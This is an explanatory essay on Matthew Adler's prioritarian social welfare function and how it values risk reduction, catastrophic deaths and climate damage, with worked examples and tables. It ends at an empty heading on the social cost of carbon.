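# Matthew Adler's prioritarian social welfare function and the evaluation of catastrophic risk

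## Adler's alternative to cost-benefit analysis, shown on safety regulation

Matthew D. Adler, a legal scholar at Duke University, argues that governments should evaluate policies with a social welfare function (SWF), a rule that ranks outcomes by everyone's well-being numbers. He defends a prioritarian SWF, which gives more weight to a gain in well-being the worse off its recipient is. The main competing method is cost-benefit analysis, which converts each person's gains and losses into money and adds them up. It has been the standard method of US agencies for more than four decades. The two methods differ most visibly on rules that change people's risk of dying. Adler developed his account for everyday rules of that kind, such as those on car design or drinking water, and the same formulas apply to disasters that could kill millions.

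Adler had earlier defended cost-benefit analysis as a rough proxy for overall well-being, in *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006), written with Eric Posner, another law professor. His next book was *Well-Being and Fair Distribution: Beyond Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2012). According to Voorhoeve's review of it, *Matthew D. Adler*, its core idea is that large public policies should maximise the expected value of a prioritarian SWF. *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019) introduces the same approach. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, applies it at length to fatal risks, and remarks in a note that the 2006 argument gives no reason to prefer cost-benefit analysis, since a utilitarian SWF measures directly what the money amounts only approximate. In his curriculum vitae, Adler (2026) also lists *What Should We Spend to Save Lives in a Pandemic?*, a June 2020 critique of the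 money values that agencies put on survival, and *Fair Innings: An Empirical Test* (2025), on the idea that the young have a stronger claim to more years of life.

### Building the method

The method starts from outcomes, which are simplified descriptions of how the world might turn out. Each outcome includes a bundle of facts about each person's whole life, such as their income and health in every year until they die. A well-being measure converts each bundle into a single number for lifetime well-being. Adler insists on whole lives because a later gain can compensate a person for a bad year, but a gain to someone else cannot.

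The SWF ranks the resulting lists of numbers. A utilitarian adds up the numbers in each list, while a prioritarian first applies a transformation function g to each number, which always rises but ever more slowly, and then adds up the results. The last component is a rule for uncertainty, since nobody knows which outcome a policy will bring. Adler calculates the prioritarian sum in every possible outcome and takes the expected value, an approach called ex post prioritarianism that other prioritarians dispute.

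The case for g rests on the Pigou-Dalton principle, according to which an outcome improves when well-being is transferred from a better-off to a worse-off person, provided the transfer narrows the gap between them, loses nothing and affects nobody else. Voorhoeve reports an example from the 2012 book in which Arthur and Bob have well-being levels of either 9 and 2 or 8 and 3. The total is 11 both times, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Adler holds that each man has one unit at stake and that Bob has the stronger claim because he is worse off. With the natural logarithm as g, the first outcome scores 2.89 and the second 3.18.

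Other views also satisfy the principle, including leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, however small that person's stake and however many others lose. Adler rejects leximin for that reason. He also wants a rule that lets an analyst ignore everyone a policy does not affect, which egalitarian rules that compare people with one another do not allow. Adler and Holtug (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, include this property, called separability, among the axioms that define the prioritarian view.

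Many functions would serve as g. Adler favours the Atkinson form:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or log w when γ = 1

Here w is lifetime well-being and γ, the priority parameter, sets how much extra weight the worse off receive. At γ = 0 the formula is utilitarian. At γ = 1 a small gain in well-being counts twice as much if it goes to someone with half as much lifetime well-being, and at γ = 2 it counts four times as much. Adler illustrates the parameter with a transfer from an American in the top fifth of incomes to one in the middle fifth, in which some of the money is lost along the way. A utilitarian approves if at least 31% of the money arrives, because a dollar does more for the poorer person. The minimum falls to 23% at γ = 1, 18% at γ = 2 and 0.1% at γ = 20.

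The Atkinson form needs a true zero of well-being, which utilitarianism doesn't need if the population is fixed. Suppose two people have well-being of 8 and 3 in one outcome, and 11 and 2 in another. With γ = 1, the Atkinson form adds the logarithms of these numbers, which ranks outcomes by their product. The first outcome ranks higher, since 8 × 3 is more than 11 × 2. Adding 10 to every number changes nothing about anybody's life, but the second outcome now ranks higher, since 21 × 12 is more than 18 × 13. An analyst therefore has to say which life counts as zero. Voorhoeve notes that in the 2012 book Adler put the zero at a life no better or worse than never existing. By 2025 Adler no longer requires the two to coincide, and in his worked example the zero is a life of any length on $1,000 a year, roughly the World Bank's line for extreme poverty.

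### What a smaller risk of death is worth

A new rule might lower some people's chance of dying this year and cost everyone a little income. The central quantity in cost-benefit analysis is the value of statistical life (VSL), the rate at which a small reduction in a person's risk of death converts into money. If someone would give up $100 to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000, their VSL is $10 million. The counterpart in Adler's method is the social value of risk reduction (SVRR), the gain in social welfare per unit of reduction in one person's risk. A person's SVRR is the expected value of g applied to their lifetime well-being if they survive the year, minus g applied to their lifetime well-being if they die now. Utilitarians calculate the same difference without applying g.

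When well-being follows people's preferences, a person's VSL equals their utilitarian SVRR divided by the expected value to them of one more dollar. A dollar matters less to the rich, so dividing by its value raises their VSL.

Adler ran a simulation on US data to see how large the differences are. It divides people into 25 groups of equal size, one for each combination of age (20, 30, 40, 50 or 60) and fifth of the income distribution. Average yearly income after taxes and transfers ranges from $21,961 in the lowest fifth to $134,840 in the highest. Income rises and then falls over a life. Survival chances come from the 2017 US life table, adjusted because poorer people die earlier. A year's well-being is the logarithm of income minus the logarithm of $1,000, and lifetime well-being is the sum over the years lived. The table gives the value of the same small cut in risk for some of the groups,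 with the value for a poor 60-year-old set at 1.

| Age and income group | VSL | SVRR, utilitarian | SVRR, γ = 1 | SVRR, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, lowest fifth | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| 20, highest fifth | 10.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 40, lowest fifth | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 40, highest fifth | 25.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 60, lowest fifth | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60, highest fifth | 12.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

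In the VSL column, a rich person's safety is worth eleven or twelve times that of a poor person of the same age. The income gap accounts for roughly a factor of six. The remaining factor of about two comes from the utilitarian SVRR, which is higher for the rich because they live longer and each extra year contains more well-being. Adler calls this utilitarian bias towards the rich unwelcome. Prioritarian weighting removes it at γ = 1 and reverses it at γ = 2.

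However, the reversal depends on lifelong poverty. If two people of the same age differ only in their income in one year, and that year is the present or a future one, the person with the higher income has the higher SVRR even under prioritarianism, because that person gains more from surviving. Only lower past income reliably raises the value of keeping someone alive.

VSL also varies oddly with age, rising from 20 to 40 and then declining. In the lowest income fifth, a 20-year-old has a slightly lower VSL than a 60-year-old, even though the 20-year-old has about 54 years left to live and the 60-year-old about 20. This is because 20-year-olds earn little ($8,331 a year in this group) and can spare few dollars for safety.

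These differences carry over to whole policies. Adler considers rules that cut the risk of death by an average of 1 in 100,000 and asks how much each rule can cost per person and still be better than doing nothing. In the cases below, everyone pays the same amount.

| Who gets the safety | Cost-benefit analysis | Utilitarian | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | $96 | $50 | $65 | $94 |
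| The 20-year-olds | $55 | $72 | $118 | $223 |
| The 60-year-olds | $64 | $27 | $24 | $20 |
| The poorest fifth | $23 | $36 | $63 | $118 |
| The richest fifth | $270 | $68 | $66 | $67 |

In the top row, the limit rises with γ even though nobody is singled out. Safety helps a person in the outcome where they would otherwise have died early, and they pay for it in the outcomes where they live on and are better off. Giving priority to the worse off therefore favours spending more on safety for each person separately. If people instead pay in proportion to income, the limits for a rule that protects everyone equally rise to $73, $105 and $165, while the cost-benefit figure stays at $96. Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026) quotes Adler's complaint that "a dollar isn't worth the same to everyone."

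US agencies apply one average value of about $10 million to everybody, rather than the values in the VSL column. Adler attributes this partly to a moral aversion to pricing lives by income and partly, perhaps, to the political influence of older voters. In his simulation the average is $9.6 million, which makes the limit $96 in every row of the table above. Using the average removes the bias towards the rich, but the agency then doesn't account for how long the people it protects have left to live or who bears the cost. The British Treasury has moved some way towards an SWF by allowing extra weight for money that goes to poorer people. The Biden administration endorsed such weights in 2023, but the Trump administration rescinded that guidance in 2025.

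Defenders of cost-benefit analysis, including the legal economist Louis Kaplow, argue that a tax change can compensate the people who lose from a rule. For example, a rule that protects everyone equally and costs $70 a head passes the cost-benefit test, whose limit is $96, but fails the utilitarian test, whose limit is $50. Since the winners gain more in money than the losers lose, some tax change could accompany the rule and leave everyone with better prospects than before. Adler grants that this argument has force, though more against utilitarians than against prioritarians like himself. But it works only if the tax change happens, and an agency that sets car standards has no power over taxes.

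### Can anyone compare well-being between people?

Every SVRR assumes that different people's well-being can be compared on a common scale. Economists have long doubted this. Lionel Robbins attacked such comparisons in 1932, and Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks then looked for ways to evaluate policies without them. Cost-benefit analysis became prominent because of that work.

Adler replies that such comparisons are common sense, that utilitarians since Bentham have relied on them, and that theories exist for making them. But his own theory has changed. In the 2012 book, one life counted as better than another only if everyone's informed preferences about whole lives, including lives as other people, ranked it higher. Voorhoeve objected that an Epicurean and a strict Lutheran will agree on very little, so too many lives would be incomparable for the method to rank policies. The 2025 book avoids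 this problem by scaling. The analyst estimates how each kind of person weighs gambles over income, then stipulates that everyone is equally well off at each of two reference incomes, $1,000 and $1 million a year in the example.

That does yield complete rankings, but Adler's own figures show a weakness in the common scale. When he splits each group into people who are more and less averse to financial risk, the utilitarian SVRR of a poor 20-year-old is 2.8 for the less averse and 6.1 for the more averse, with the same income and the same chance of survival. The order depends on the choice of reference points, as Adler openly says. With γ = 1 the figures are much closer, at 5.3 and 4.6. The sceptic is therefore partly right, since the common scale is less a discovery about people than a convention that someone has to defend. But this hardly seems a reason to go back to adding up dollars,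 which makes a worse comparison between people by treating a dollar as worth the same to everyone.

A more practical worry is that a prioritarian needs to know how a treatment's benefits are distributed across people at different levels of well-being. Voorhoeve points out that a health agency often does not know even the average benefit. Separability reduces the data needed, because the analyst can leave out everyone the policy does not affect.

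### Why the young come first

When young and old people face equal risk, lifetime prioritarianism favours the young for two reasons. They usually have more years to lose, which utilitarians also count. Someone who dies young has also had less life, so the loss falls on a person who would end up worse off.

Suppose that each year of life adds one unit of well-being and that anyone who survives the present danger lives to 80. Rescue gives a 20-year-old 60 more years and a 60-year-old 20 more, so a utilitarian values the younger person's rescue three times as much. Under prioritarianism, the ratio is 4.8 with γ = 1 and 9 with γ = 2. More generally, Adler reports that for two people with the same income and survival chances at each age, any prioritarian g places a higher relative value on protecting the younger person than utilitarianism does. This holds even in unusual cases where utilitarianism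 favours the older person, for example because life gets much better late on.

Adler connects the result with the "fair innings" idea that everyone has a claim to a reasonable span of life before others get more. The surveys of citizens he cites give this some support. People show no wish to favour the rich in saving lives, and they insist less on ignoring age than on ignoring income.

With γ = 2, the same arithmetic makes rescuing a one-month-old baby count about 320 times as much as rescuing the 20-year-old, because the baby's lifetime well-being at death is so close to zero. Few people would accept that ratio. Adler leaves infant deaths out of his main analysis and treats them separately in the last chapter of the book, so the simple formula is best read as applying to people who have already lived some years.

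### How much priority is too much?

The method does not fix γ, and Adler leaves the degree of priority to further deliberation. Nebel and Stefánsson argue in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution* that no choice will look reasonable in every case. They begin with two people who could both have a well-being of 50, or could have 49.1 and 51, which is 0.1 more in total. Preferring the equal pair seems moderate. But a prioritarian who has that preference at every level of well-being must also prefer everyone being at some level to half of them being 8 units lower and the other half being higher by any amount, however large.

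The proof works by compounding. Suppose, to use rounder numbers, that a loss of half a unit always outweighs a gain of one unit. Then each further unit must be worth less than half of the one before. All the units above a given level are together worth no more than twice the first of them, so even an unlimited gain is worth less than a very modest loss. The result is weaker, but does not disappear, if this preference is dropped for people who are already well off. If a loss of 0.75 outweighs a gain of 1 only up to level 100, everyone at 75 must still be better than half at 55 and half at 1.67 million.

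This version does not apply to Adler's Atkinson function, because the priority it gives to a fixed gap fades as people become better off. A second version is aimed at the Atkinson function. Only proportions matter under this function, so a preference that holds at one level holds at all levels. If a 0.5% loss to one person outweighs a 1% gain to another who starts from the same level, then a 2% loss outweighs any gain, however large.

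How serious this problem is depends on γ. Under the formula, a preference for 0.5% over 1% requires a γ of about 96, and even the mild-looking preference for 50 and 50 over 49.1 and 51 requires about 5.6. Adler's simulation uses values of 1 and 2, at which the unequal pair ranks higher. A prioritarian who stays in that range avoids the worst results by giving very little priority to the worse off when the stakes are small, which Nebel and Stefánsson count as one of the two horns of their dilemma. It seems the easier horn to accept, because hardly anyone has firm views about tenths of a unit of lifetime well-being.

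Yet γ = 2 also has a problem when the stakes are large. If two people start level, one person's loss of half their lifetime well-being outweighs any gain to the other. For any γ above 1, there is some fractional loss that no gain to the other person can outweigh, because g has an upper bound. Nebel and Stefánsson credit Adler with stressing a related point, that the members of the Atkinson family with the most extreme results put a bound on the moral value of well-being. They reply that even a well-motivated bound would not make it reasonable to turn down an enormous gain to spare someone a loss of 2%. At γ = 1, g has no upper bound, and doubling one person's lifetime well-being exactly offsets halving the other's.

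## Many deaths at once or the same number scattered

Car-safety rules prevent deaths that happen one at a time, while a dam failure or a pandemic can kill many people at once. It is a separate question whether a government should do more to prevent many deaths at once than to prevent the same number of scattered deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared three problems, each with 200 expected deaths: a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, an even chance that 400 die, and the certain death of 200. He would give priority to the first. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, discuss his example and define catastrophe aversion as a preference for a narrower spread in the number of deaths when the expected number is the same, and catastrophe acceptance as the opposite preference.

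Cost-benefit analysis treats many deaths at once the same as an equal expected number scattered, because it multiplies the expected number of deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL). Prioritarians disagree among themselves, because they have several ways of handling uncertainty that give different answers when people's fates are linked.

### Four policies compared

Suppose that a full life has a well-being of 100, that someone who dies early has 25, and that g, the function that gives priority to the worse off, is the square root. A government has four options:

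- A: there is an even chance that everyone dies early and an even chance that no one does.
- B: exactly half the people die early, and a lottery decides who.
- C: exactly half the people die early, and everyone knows beforehand who they are.
- D: everyone has a well-being of 60 for certain.

A, B and C follow an example that the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967. D adds a safe option, but its expected well-being per head is lower than the 62.5 under each of the other three.

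Ex post prioritarianism, which Adler defends, applies g before taking the expected value. Under A, each person has an even chance of a well-being of 100 or 25, which g transforms to √100 = 10 or √25 = 5, so the expected value per person is 7.5. Ex ante prioritarianism applies g after taking each person's expected well-being, which is 62.5, so A scores √62.5, or about 7.91, per person.

Expected EDE prioritarianism, proposed by the economist Marc Fleurbaey, evaluates each outcome as a whole. For each one, the analyst finds the equally distributed equivalent (EDE), the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value of those levels. Everyone is equal in both outcomes of A, so the EDEs are 100 and 25, and the score is their average, 62.5. Under B, half the people end up with 100 and half with 25, whatever the result of the lottery. The average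 square root of their well-being is 7.5, so the EDE is 7.5², or 56.25, in both outcomes, and that is also the score. The table gives all the scores per head, which are comparable only within a column.

| Policy | Utilitarian | Ex post | Ex ante | Expected EDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all die early or none | 62.5 | 7.5 | 7.91 | 62.5 |
| B: half die, by lottery | 62.5 | 7.5 | 7.91 | 56.25 |
| C: half die, known beforehand | 62.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 56.25 |
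| D: 60 for certain | 60 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 60 |

A utilitarian considers only the expected total and ranks D last because it is 2.5 units per person lower. The ex post rule ranks D first. Falling from 60 to 25 lowers the square-root value by 2.75, while rising from 60 to 100 raises it by only 2.25, so an even chance of 25 or 100 is worse than a certain 60. A, B and C tie because each produces the same expected mix of full and short lives.

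Under the ex ante rule, A and B come first because everyone has good prospects, and C comes last because half the people have bad prospects from the start. Under expected EDE, A comes first because nobody ends up worse off than anyone else, and B and C come last because in both, half the people always end up worse off than the other half.

A catastrophe-averse government would rank B above A, because B always kills half the population, while A kills either everyone or no one. None of the four rules does this. Utilitarianism and the ex post and ex ante rules give A and B the same score, because they depend only on each person's own lottery over well-being, which is the same under both. Expected EDE ranks A higher. Adler gives a similar example with two people, Raj and Sadie, who each have an even chance of surviving. The expected EDE score is 85 if they live or die together, 83 if their fates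 are independent and 81 if exactly one of them dies.

An analyst can build in catastrophe aversion by applying a second concave function to each outcome's prioritarian sum before taking the expected value. Rheinberger and Treich show that a convex function gives catastrophe acceptance instead, and expected EDE is one example. With either function, the ranking of two policies can depend on people whom neither policy affects.

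### Equity against catastrophe aversion

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that catastrophe aversion conflicts with a preference for spreading risk evenly. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, so there will be exactly one death. If each instead faces an independent 50% risk, the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 25% chance of no deaths and a 25% chance of two. Anyone who prefers to share the risk must therefore accept a wider spread of possible death tolls.

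Keeney assumed that people's risks are independent, which is rarely true in a disaster. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, 2018) drop that assumption and work out when a stronger correlation between two people's risks makes the combination more catastrophic. The conflict remains as long as evening out two people's risks does not reduce the correlation between them. Moving from C to B is an exception. It equalizes everyone's risk without changing the death toll, because the lottery ties one person's survival to another's death. A health service rationing a scarce drug could hold such a lottery, but nobody can arrange one for an earthquake.

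Surveys give little support to the idea that the public is catastrophe averse. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% said yes, and 67% thought the separate accidents would be worse.

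Some of these answers probably reflect concern for fairness. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people to divide a serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, while giving double doses to half would leave that half with a 5% risk and the rest with a 15% risk. All but one person chose equal doses. That choice raises the variance in the number of deaths only slightly, from 8.75 to 9, and people nearly always chose the option they had called fairer.

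The wording of the question also matters. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked people to choose between the certain loss of one unidentified life and a risk to everyone in the group. Most preferred the certain loss, which is the catastrophe-averse answer. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the risk to everyone. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 78% chose a gamble over a certain result when the options listed deaths, but 72% chose the certain result when the same options listed lives saved.

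Most of these studies concern fewer than 1,000 hypothetical deaths. One that asked about nuclear accidents with 4,000 to 20,000 deaths did find aversion. Psychologists also suspect that people become numb to large numbers, in which case the answers would reflect a failure of imagination more than a considered view. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about how a government should treat a risk to millions, but they count against the common claim that the public demands extra protection from large accidents.

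### Why Adler takes the expected value last

Adler rejects the ex ante rule mainly because it violates Dominance, the principle that one policy is better than another if every possible outcome of the first is better than every possible outcome of the second. B ends with half the people at 100 and half at 25, whoever loses the lottery. A prioritarian with a square-root g ranks that outcome below everyone at 60, which is the outcome of D. The ex ante rule still ranks B above D, so an official who follows it chooses a policy that is certain to turn out worse by the official's own standard for outcomes. The official would also regret the choice once the lottery was over, because B would then have become C, which ranks below D.

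Adler supports Dominance with the maxim that people should do what they know a fully informed adviser with the same aims would recommend. An adviser who could foresee the lottery's result would recommend D, whatever the result.

One attraction of the ex ante rule is that it favours holding the lottery over picking the victims. The forum post *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests* defends the rule on the ground that a person can complain of unfairness if they have a worse chance than someone else, though its author is not fully convinced by the defence. This explains why B might be better than C, but it hardly explains why B should be better than D, where nobody has a worse chance than anyone else. However, the ex post rule gives B and C the same score, so an official who follows it has no reason to hold the lottery unless the lottery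 itself makes people's lives go better.

Expected EDE satisfies Dominance, but Adler objects that it lets the well-being of unaffected people change which policy ranks higher. In his example, a government chooses between two policies that affect Charles and Deb but make no difference to Ernie. If Ernie has a well-being of 12 in one possible situation and 100 in the other, the first policy scores higher, by 15.53 to 15.51. If Ernie has 5 and 6 instead, the second policy scores higher, by 5.27 to 5.26. A fully informed adviser would know which situation was the real one, and the adviser's choice would not depend on Ernie in either. Adler notes that the argument about the adviser assumes causal decision theory, an account of rational choice that he accepts and others dispute.

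The rule is also hard to use because it depends on unaffected people. An analyst would need to know how well the lives of past generations went, or find a reason to leave them out. The analyst would also need the probability of every combination of deaths, because people who live near the same factory may die in the same accident. With the ex post rule, the analyst needs only each person's own prospects.

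Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, prove that a short list of conditions leads to the ex post rule and to no other. Three of the conditions concern risk or small changes:

- Policies rank by the expected value of some measure of social welfare.
- People whose well-being in every possible situation is the same under both policies do not affect the ranking.
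- Slight changes in well-being do not make the ranking jump.

The other two conditions apply where there is no risk. A gain to one person that leaves nobody worse off is an improvement, and so is a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle. For a fixed population of at least three people, a ranking meets all five conditions if and only if it is ex post prioritarian. Someone who rejects Adler's rule must therefore reject at least one of the five.

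### The objection that everyone expects to do worse

The ex post rule ranks D above A, although everyone's expected well-being is 62.5 under A and only 60 under D. This violates the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires a government to favour a policy that raises someone's expected well-being and lowers nobody's, and to be indifferent when each person's expected well-being is the same under both policies. A similar result appears in Adler's simulation, where a safety rule that protects everyone equally and costs $60 per person passes his test at γ = 1 even though it lowers total expected well-being.

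The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a government must be utilitarian if it ranks policies by the expected value of social welfare, counts everyone equally, and satisfies ex ante Pareto. Under B, for example, a fair lottery decides which of two people will have 100 and which will have 25. Each expects 62.5, so ex ante Pareto makes B exactly as good as 62.5 for both. The two possible results differ only in who gets what, so an impartial government values them equally. Each result must then be as good as 62.5 for both, which is the utilitarian ranking and gives no priority to the worse off.

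Critics of prioritarianism use this to argue for utilitarianism. They say an official who imposes D cannot claim to be acting for anyone's benefit if each citizen would be better off in expectation with A.

Adler replies that ex ante Pareto looks like the ordinary Pareto principle for outcomes but lacks its justification. Nobody has a complaint when everyone actually ends up at least as well off, but a policy that gives everyone at least as much expected well-being may still be certain to make some people worse off, even if nobody knows in advance who they will be. In one of his examples, a safe policy gives three people 50 each, while the alternative gives them 70, 50 and 30, with chance deciding who gets which. Each person's expected well-being is 50 either way. Adler argues that a prioritarian should choose the safe policy, because the loss to whoever ends up with 30 matters more morally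 than the gain to whoever ends up with 70. He adds that the conflict affects any SWF that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, and concedes that his rejection of ex ante Pareto is probably a minority view among specialists.

This seems a good answer about B, but A is harder. Everyone under A shares one fate, so there is no unlucky minority whose losses could outweigh the gains of others. The main attraction of Fleurbaey's rule is that it satisfies ex ante Pareto in exactly such cases. Adler answers in a note that uncertainty undermines even this restricted principle. Suppose everyone could have a well-being of 50 for certain, or share a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a far higher level and 10 otherwise. If the higher level is above 40,010, the principle requires the gamble, though there is a 99.9% chance that it will leave everyone worse off.

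However, the ex post rule with a square-root g also requires this gamble once the prize exceeds about 15 million. The example is therefore an objection to expected values in general as much as to ex ante Pareto. The better reason for ranking D above A is that the alternatives have costs of their own, and Adler and colleagues prove that some cost is unavoidable. They show that no ranking can meet all three of these conditions:

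- When everyone shares the same risk, two policies with the same expected well-being are equally good.
- Making everyone equal in every situation, with the totals unchanged, is an improvement.
- People whom the choice does not affect do not influence the ranking.

The idea of the proof can be shown with two people, Ann and Bob, and a coin toss. Suppose both get 2 on heads and 0 on tails. By the condition about shared risk, this is as good as each getting 1 for certain. That is better than Ann getting 2 on heads and Bob getting 2 on tails, because it makes them equal without changing the total. So a shared fate is better than opposite fates, and if Ann wins on heads, it is better for Bob to win on heads too. Now suppose Ann wins on tails instead, whichever policy the government chooses. The choice still makes no difference to her, so the ranking of Bob's two options should stay the same, and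 it should still be better for him to win on heads. But he and Ann would then have opposite fates, which contradicts the earlier result that a shared fate is better.

Adler gives up the condition about shared risk, Fleurbaey gives up the one about unaffected people, and utilitarians and ex ante prioritarians give up the one about equality. Fleurbaey's position also respects individual prospects less than it first appears to, since expected EDE ranks A above B although every person faces the same chances under both. Adler's choice looks the most workable for ordinary regulation, where any given rule leaves most people unaffected. Independence from unaffected people matters less for a disaster that would hit everybody, so the case for his rule is weaker there.

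### When one death makes another life worse

The analysis so far assumes that an early death reduces only the well-being of the person who dies. Adler drops this assumption when he discusses what he calls interdependent fates. In his example, Darsh's health will be better if his friend or relative Mario is alive. The analyst starts with the probability of each combination of their lifespans and uses these to work out Darsh's prospects. If there is a 60% chance that both are alive in a given year and a 20% chance that only Darsh is, then Darsh, if alive, has a 75% chance of being in better health. Mario's death can also reduce Darsh's well-being directly, if the theory of well-being counts Darsh's wish for Mario to live.

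The ex post formula is unchanged and still depends only on each person's own lottery. But those lotteries now include harm from other people's deaths, so the number of people who die together can matter.

The formula can then rank a mass disaster as worse than scattered deaths with the same expected toll. Adler does not work out such a case, but his method extends easily to one. Suppose one hazard is certain to kill 10% of a population, and society otherwise carries on as before. Another has a 20% chance of killing half the population, in which case hospitals and food supplies fail and the survivors' lifetime well-being drops from 100 to 64. Both have an expected toll of 10%. With the square-root g, the steady hazard scores 9.5 and the disaster 9.3. A steady hazard would have to kill 14% of the population to score 9.3, so each expected death in the disaster counts as much as 1.4 deaths from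 the steady hazard. The utilitarian figure is almost 1.5, because utilitarianism gives the survivors' losses more weight relative to the deaths than prioritarianism does.

Interdependence can also make it better for people to live or die together. If grief lowers the survivors' well-being under B from 100 to 81, B scores 7.0 while A stays at 7.5, because A leaves no one bereaved. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same point in 1968 about a family of four who must fly, knowing that one of four aircraft is defective. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they split up, but if they fly together, none of them can be left mourning the others.

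Under Adler's rule, therefore, whether deaths together are worse than scattered deaths depends on what happens to the survivors. This is an empirical question that is difficult to answer for large disasters. Adler suggests dividing the population into groups whose members' lives affect one another and modelling each group separately. This is manageable for couples and families. But if a disaster could cause a whole economy to collapse, everyone belongs to the same group, and the analyst again needs the probability of every combination of deaths, which is part of what made expected EDE so hard to use.

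## Climate catastrophe and human extinction

Adler has applied his method more fully to climate change than to any other large-scale danger, mainly with the economist Nicolas Treich. Most of the harm would fall on people not yet born, so the evaluation depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a dollar counts when it is received in the future.

Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, reject two reasons for discounting future well-being. Many economists give well-being less weight simply because it comes later, which Adler and Treich consider a breach of impartiality, since nobody's interests matter less because of their date of birth. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government, discounted well-being for the chance that humanity will have died out. Climate policy can change that chance, so an analyst should model it explicitly.

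The other reason is that future people may be richer, in which case a dollar does less for them. Utilitarians accept this reason too, but prioritarians discount further because richer people also have higher well-being. Suppose people now consume $10,000 a year, and well-being is the logarithm of consumption, scaled to equal zero at $1,000. Adler and Treich's formula then gives these values for one more dollar to a future person, relative to a value of 1 for one more dollar to a present person.

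| Future consumption per year | Utilitarian | Prioritarian, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| $10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| $5,000 | 2 | 2.9 |
| $1,500 | 6.7 | 38 |
| $1,100 | 9.1 | 220 |

If consumption reaches $40,000 in 70 years, a utilitarian discounts at 2.0% a year and a prioritarian at 2.7%, so the prioritarian will spend less on protecting these richer people from climate damage. If a catastrophe instead cuts consumption to $5,000, the rates are −1.0% and −1.5%, and the prioritarian will spend more. Priority for the worse off therefore strengthens the case for climate policy when the people protected will be worse off than those who pay, and weakens it when they will be better off.

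Defenders of time discounting argue that without it, the present generation would have to live in poverty for the sake of its descendants. Adler and Treich reply that priority for the worse off limits this sacrifice even without discounting. In a simple version of their model, whatever one generation saves grows fourfold by the next, and well-being is the square root of consumption. Without discounting, a utilitarian would let the first generation consume only 20% of its output, while a prioritarian with γ = 1 would let it consume 50%.

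### The dismal theorem

The last rows of the table point to a difficulty that the economist Martin Weitzman described in 2009 in what he called the dismal theorem. The theorem assumes that the probability of climate damage falls only slowly as the damage gets worse. It also uses a standard well-being function, under which an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Small probabilities of near-total ruin then make the expected benefit of passing one more dollar to the future infinite, which, taken literally, would justify almost any sacrifice now.

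A utilitarian can avoid this problem by choosing a well-being function that keeps the value of a dollar finite, or by assuming that consumption never falls below some minimum. Adler and Treich suggest that the problem may be harder for prioritarians to avoid. With the Atkinson form of g, the value of a gain in well-being grows without limit as a person's well-being approaches zero, even if zero well-being is set at consumption of $1,000 a year rather than at zero consumption.

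Whether the expected value is infinite depends on γ and the probabilities. If people could end up at any level just above zero, and these levels are roughly equally likely, the expected value of a further gain is finite for γ below 1 and infinite for γ of 1 or more. Adler's simulations use γ values of 1 and 2.

Adler and Treich favour putting the zero at or below the lowest level that could occur, partly because the Atkinson function cannot rank outcomes in which anyone has negative well-being. A zero strictly below that level keeps every value finite, but the result then depends on how far below it the zero is. Moving the zero from $1,000 to $500 cuts the value in the table's last row from 220 to 35. For a severe catastrophe, the choice of zero can therefore decide how much the present generation should give up.

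### Saving when the future is uncertain

The discount rates above assume that future wealth is known. Adler and Treich (2016), in *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism*, study a planner who must divide a resource of unknown size between two generations. The first generation must consume its share before anyone learns how much there is in total.

Suppose the cake is equally likely to be 50 or 150, well-being is the square root of consumption, and γ = 1. A utilitarian gives the first generation 34. The ex ante rule, which applies g to expected well-being, gives it 37.5. The ex post rule, which applies g to the well-being people end up with, gives it 31.7.

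The utilitarian plan leaves the second generation with either 16 or 116 units of cake. Its well-being averages 7.4, compared with 5.8 for the first generation. An ex ante prioritarian therefore regards the second generation as better off and moves some cake back to the first. An ex post prioritarian is more concerned about the possibility that the second generation gets only 16, and saves more to guard against it.

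The ex ante result holds whenever people become less averse to a given gamble as they get richer, which economists usually assume. The ex post rule leads to more saving than utilitarianism under a more complicated condition, but the standard functions satisfy it, including the Atkinson g combined with well-being functions like the square root. With those functions, Fleurbaey's expected EDE rule leads to the same amount of saving as utilitarianism when the risk is small.

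In climate policy, priority for the worse off therefore strengthens the precautionary case for using less energy today only under the ex post rule, which Adler defends. Under the ex ante rule, it weakens that case, which is awkward for people who prefer that rule because it seems fairer. However, the model assumes that the size of the risk doesn't depend on how much the first generation consumes, whereas burning more fuel increases climate risk.

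### The social cost of carbon

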